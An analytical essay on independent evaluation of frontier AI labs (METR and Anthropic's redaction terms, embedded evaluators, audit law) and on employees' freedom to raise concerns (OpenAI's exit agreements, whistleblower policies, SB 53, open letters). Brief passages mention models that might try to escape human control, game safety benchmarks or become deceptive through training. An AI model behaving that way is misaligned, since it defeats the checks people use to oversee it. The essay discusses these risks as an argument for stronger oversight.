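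Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for inviting them voluntarily, but that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Both points seem right. Apollo can examine training data and monitoring records that outsiders could not otherwise see, but an evaluator who meets only the employees OpenAI selects is unlikely to hear from those most worried about its practices.

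### The first reports since October

The terms still varied widely in METR's next publications. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of the August report. The review appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangements, but METR had agreed to do it before the announcement. Anthropic could still veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't test the facts behind the argument.

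A much deeper assessment followed on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews with staff. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

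Some important figures still became public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a measure of general capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. It also revealed that Anthropic had trained three unreleased models since the summer.

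Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second concern is the one Bostrom raises about published methods, and it is plausible here. But it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell which of the two led to any particular redaction.

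An evaluator can tell the public that a report is misleading without revealing the evidence, as METR did in a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the public and private versions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which readers of that version alone could not have known. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

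The terms of METR's work for Anthropic during 2026 differed as follows.

| Publication | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March | Could redact or veto it |
| Summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, September | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Could redact or veto it |
| Assessment of faster AI research, 5 November | Could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had |

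Neither publication from the autumn tests Anthropic's third tier. McCandlish said that the November assessment began well before the embedded-evaluator scheme and is separate from it. The assessment's redaction terms were also broader than the scheme's, covering all non-public information rather than a few categories. METR's *Updates* list, which runs to 5 November, includes no report from the six embedded employees.

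### Why a verdict may not be enough

Even when an evaluator is completely independent, readers have to trust its judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such trust is a poor basis for safety standards, because research on how humans could lose control of AI is still young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Companies also rarely make structured claims that an outsider could simply confirm or reject.

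The comparison with accounting helps explain her worry. An auditor's short statement that a company's accounts are in order is informative because auditors follow published rules, and other auditors know what the statement implies. But two AI evaluators could read the same evidence and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule.

METR made much the same criticism of its own November assessment. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the redacted evidence, which had several plausible interpretations. METR therefore said the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

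Confidential reviews still have some use despite Cotra's argument, since the alternative is often the company's word alone. But the argument is a reason to give the same secret evidence to more than one evaluator. Readers would then learn whether the evaluators agreed, even if nobody could publish the evidence.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to catch dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. It is weakest on who chooses and pays the examiners, how many there are and what they can demand.

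Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, unlike a bank, whose regulator assigns its examiners. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company can influence evaluators without threatening them, because it can invite a more agreeable one next time.

Funding is a smaller problem for METR than for some other evaluators. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no payment for its company assessments, although companies give it model access and free use of the models for its tests and research. METR runs on donations, and in August it reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses any conflicts it can't remove.

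Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is less clearly independent. It is owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Faculty may still do honest work, but Accenture has a great deal to lose if the relationship ends. Accountants face a similar conflict when they audit a company that also buys other services from them.

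Staffing is a problem even for METR. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", while large banks get teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Other security specialists in the same article were more positive, and one called the announcement the best news of his week.

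A small team of evaluators who choose documents at random is likely to miss a problem that only a few documents mention. Suppose a lab produces 4,800 relevant documents a week, and six evaluators can each read 40 of them carefully. Together they would read 240, or 5%.

| Documents that reveal the problem | Chance that the evaluators read at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

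Employees who can speak freely will direct evaluators to the documents that matter, so real evaluators don't choose documents at random. This makes it more serious when a company decides whom they may interview. Evaluators can also use AI systems to search the material. METR and Redwood did this at OpenAI, but reported that their AI agents had much worse judgement than people.

More money won't quickly solve the staffing problem. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite recent donations. AI companies want to hire people with the same skills.

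The biggest difference from banking is that METR has no legal authority. A bank examiner can demand records, and the regulator can punish a bank that refuses or order it to change its behaviour. METR can publish a complaint or withdraw. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose its access to the company and Anthropic would lose some of its reputation.

### Voluntary promises and the law

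Independent evaluation is one of four safety measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026. The accord is one page long and doesn't say how evaluators should work. A company could apparently honour the accord with a first-tier arrangement, in which the company approves every report. OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord.

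Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control over their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. They need that protection even if they control publication, because a company that can't veto a critical report may still be able to refuse access for the next one.

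Current laws leave companies with most of the control. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, so a company that hardly used any could apparently comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require outside audits. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their riskiest models, but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

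An audit law would need to address the points where the bank comparison fails. It could let a public body assign the evaluator, make companies pay into a common fund, and penalise a company that withholds records. It could also require a regulator to read the redacted evidence and decide disputes over what the public may see. Under Anthropic's current terms, METR can object to a redaction, but nobody outside the company can reverse the redaction.

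## Employees' freedom to raise concerns

An outside evaluator can easily miss a problem that nobody at the company mentions. Employees work with the models every day, so they may know that a team cut a test short, left a safeguard off or ignored a warning.

In July 2024, employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. In a letter to Sam Altman, US Senator Grassley (2024) quoted employees as saying that the company had "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety procedures. A system card gives the results of such tests but not how much time the testers had.

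Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that whistleblowers are probably the only way for the public to learn whether companies follow their voluntary safety standards. They matter even more for models that a company uses only internally, such as those that employees described to Axios in November 2026. But employees can be wrong, because they may see only part of a project or have a grudge against a manager. Many also own shares, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

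### Five ways to speak

Suppose an engineer learns that her company switched off its model-monitoring system for a month and told nobody outside the company. The rules that apply to her depend on what she says and to whom.

| What the engineer does | What mainly governs it |
|---|---|
| Calls the company careless in public, without revealing any secrets | A non-disparagement clause, if she signed one |
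| Publishes the monitoring records | Her duty of confidentiality |
| Tells the company's compliance team | The company's whistleblowing policy, and sometimes the law |
| Tells a government authority | Whistleblower law, which may protect her even if the records are confidential |
| Gives the records to a journalist | Her duty of confidentiality, with little legal protection in the US and limited protection in the EU |

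A confidentiality duty limits what information employees can share, while a non-disparagement clause limits their criticism of the company, even when it relies only on public facts. A company needs some confidentiality to protect its customers and trade secrets, but a ban on criticism mostly protects its reputation.

Such restrictions can last long after someone leaves. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote a critical book about the company. According to Transformer, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book. On stage in London in 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached Facebook.

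### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. In an extract quoted by Willison, its reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

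Employees at start-ups often accept lower salaries in return for equity, so OpenAI was threatening to take back part of their pay. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called this "egregious and unusual." For many employees, the equity was worth millions of dollars. An employee with $2 million in equity who saw a 5% chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $100,000 for speaking out.

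OpenAI also pressured people to sign quickly. In two cases, the documents expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign, OpenAI warned that it would exclude him from future share sales. OpenAI was a private company, so former employees depended on the sales it organised to turn their equity into money, and he could have been left with equity he was unable to sell.

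Altman apologised after the first report, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents that he and other senior executives had signed, including incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave the company very broad power to take equity back. He may have signed without reading the clause, but his signature makes it harder to excuse his not knowing about it.

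OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents. It also released former employees from existing clauses, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees said nothing because they had no complaints or because they had signed an agreement they weren't allowed to mention.

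### The complaint about reports to regulators

The exit agreements mainly restricted public criticism. A letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, dated 1 July 2024, alleged that OpenAI had also illegally discouraged staff from talking to the government. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the letter was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers and referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed.

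Whistleblower Network News lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's employment agreements:

- They banned disparagement without exempting reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- They required the company's consent before employees gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- They required employees to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves broke securities law.
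- They made employees give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The consent rule would have been especially harmful because an employee would have had to identify herself to the company before reporting it. Grassley asked OpenAI how many requests for consent it had received since the start of 2023 and whether it had allowed the disclosures. According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators.

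The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) said the case concerned AI safety as well as investors. The connection is reasonable, since an agreement that scares employees away from one regulator will probably scare them away from others. But the letter and the press release give only the accusers' side.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

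On 4 June 2024, between the Vox report and the letter to the SEC, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Don't ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
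2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let them raise concerns with the public and with those same bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that employees should first raise concerns through an anonymous process if an adequate one exists. Until one does, they wanted employees to remain free to raise concerns publicly.

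One objection is that employees would have to judge whether the company's process for raising concerns was adequate, and could reveal valuable or dangerous information by mistake. Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, tried to narrow this problem in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by distinguishing trade secrets from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. For example, an engineer could reveal that a monitoring system was off without explaining how it works.

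This distinction helps, but it doesn't cover every case. If a new training method makes a model deceptive, employees may find it hard to explain the danger without revealing something about the method. Information with no commercial value can also be dangerous to disclose, because attackers who learn of a broken safeguard could exploit it before the company repairs it.

Open criticism may also damage trust inside a lab. A team that expects a colleague to publish its discussions may write less down and invite fewer people to meetings. It could easily use need-to-know rules as an excuse to exclude safety staff, who are the people most likely to object. This is a serious argument against letting individuals publish confidential material whenever they see fit, but a weak one for non-disparagement clauses, because an employee can criticise a company without repeating anything said in a meeting.

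### A concern under OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its agreements (OpenAI, 2024), and issued a longer version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). An employee's report would follow one of two routes, depending on whether OpenAI treated it as misconduct or as an "AI Safety Concern."

OpenAI employees can report misconduct to their manager, the legal department, human resources, the compliance team or an anonymous service called the Integrity Line. Misconduct includes breaking the law or intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, check for conflicts of interest and assign an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews people. The investigator then discusses the findings with the appropriate manager, who helps decide on discipline. OpenAI normally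 promises the employee an update within 30 days and may inform the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious.

Safety concerns at OpenAI include weak safeguards and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussions first, but staff can go to the compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. The compliance team consults experts on the subject and can refer the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it.

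This review is meant to check that the right people have enough information to make the decision, and OpenAI states that it is not "a formal investigation." If they knew the monitoring system was off and accepted the risk, the review could end there, even if the engineer still thought they were wrong. Under the misconduct route, an investigator would try to find out whether somebody had broken a rule. A lot therefore depends on how OpenAI classifies the report, and the same event could fit both categories.

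OpenAI's process for handling employees' concerns has several possible conflicts of interest. Transformer criticised the company's 2024 policy because the reporting channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Under the 2026 policy, the compliance team handles safety concerns, but its staff still work for OpenAI. The experts they consult may have helped build the system under review or approve its release. OpenAI promises a conflict check for misconduct reports but doesn't mention one in its description of safety reviews.

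OpenAI prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating an employee, against anyone who reports a concern in good faith. But it doesn't count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so an employee who gets a bad review after making a report may have to prove that the two are connected. Reporting anonymously helps, and OpenAI says it can't use metadata from its Integrity Line to identify anyone. But if only eight people had access to a project, the content of a report about it could still reveal who wrote it.

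Staff may report concerns to an outside authority, including Congress, without telling OpenAI, but the company's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct that colleagues should report. OpenAI therefore accepts part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted, but not a general right to publish confidential information after the internal process fails.

### Anthropic's policy and the other companies

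The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for companies to publish their policies on raising concerns, shared its criticisms of OpenAI's 2024 policy with the company's leaders. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

Anthropic took longer to publish its policy. In the November 2025 survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it said it had a policy but kept it private. It released a policy the following month, which AIWI considered only partial. Anthropic treated internal reports that it had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected from retaliation. AIWI wanted to know which law provided this protection, and how far the policy covered research partners and others who weren't direct employees.

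In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, Anthropic had also promised to let staff report violations anonymously to the official in charge of the policy. Reports about that official would go to one or more directors, which deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic also promised that its non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses existed. OpenAI's old agreements had been so effective because they restricted both.

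OpenAI gives more detail about what happens to a report and covers a wider range of safety concerns. Anthropic's promise is more specific about violations of one policy, which makes it easier to tell whether a report qualifies but helps less when the danger comes from something the policy allows.

In December 2025, four of the six major AI companies that AIWI tracked still published no whistleblowing policy. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, but he wouldn't name the company. He also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. These statistics would help outsiders judge whether employees trust a policy enough to use it, since a detailed policy can look convincing even if nobody does.

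### Protection in law

A company can rewrite its own policy, so employees also need protection that it can't withdraw. The table compares California's SB 53 with EU law and with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill, as introduced | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | Current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and others |
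| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A substantial and specific danger to the public, a violation of federal AI law, or a security lapse that could help foreign thieves | A breach of EU law in the areas covered, including the AI Act |
| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
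| Remedy for retaliation | A court order, and legal fees if the employee wins | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Varies by country, but the employer must justify its treatment of the employee |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers such as biological weapons. If an employee shows that reporting such a risk contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. For safety concerns, OpenAI's policy promises only to tell the employee when the review is over, which is less than the law gives covered staff.

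Transformer notes that SB 53 covers fewer workers than SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and sets a higher threshold for what they can report. If the engineer worked on products, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her. California's general whistleblower law still could if she reasonably believed the company had broken a law. She might have a good case if the company had promised continuous monitoring in its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Without such a promise, she might have no violation to report, even if the danger she found was real.

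The federal bill would close much of this gap by protecting more workers and covering dangers that aren't illegal. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights, the kind of problem the letter to the SEC described.

EU law goes furthest in protecting public disclosure. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, it may protect someone who goes to the press if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. It may also protect someone who expects an authority to expose them to retaliation or who fears that evidence will be destroyed. This is close to what the "Right to Warn" letter asked for, except that legal conditions replace the employee's own judgement.

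### What staff said openly in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories.

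A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 867 of them named. The signatures include 533 from people at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In 2024, all four "Right to Warn" signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

Some of the named signatories also added blunt comments. One Google employee worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. A manager at Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it. Staff at these companies can evidently publicly express great alarm about the industry under their own names.

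But no one had to oppose their employer to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The request was also mild. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. The "Right to Warn" letter, by contrast, accused companies of silencing their staff and asked them to give up some of their power.

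The signatories were mostly expressing opinions about where AI is heading. The engineer knows a specific fact that her company hasn't disclosed, and she could lose her job for revealing it. The employees who described unreleased models to Axios in November were in a situation more like hers, and they spoke anonymously.

It is also hard to learn much from the people who didn't sign. Mowshowitz quotes estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so these percentages are rough. Mowshowitz also thinks the organisers focused on senior people, in which case many others may not have known about the statement before it was published.

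OpenAI's 3.3% could mean that 5% of its staff agreed with the statement and two-thirds of those signed, or that half agreed and one in 15 of those signed. The count also doesn't show why people who agreed didn't sign. Some may have feared for their careers, while others may dislike petitions or have wanted a stronger one.

The 267 anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total, are slightly more informative. These people didn't want their names on the request even though their employers largely shared it. Some may have been avoiding online abuse or protecting their prospects elsewhere, so their anonymity doesn't prove that they feared their employers. An anonymous survey run by an outside group would be better evidence, especially if it asked staff whether they had ever kept a safety concern to themselves and why.
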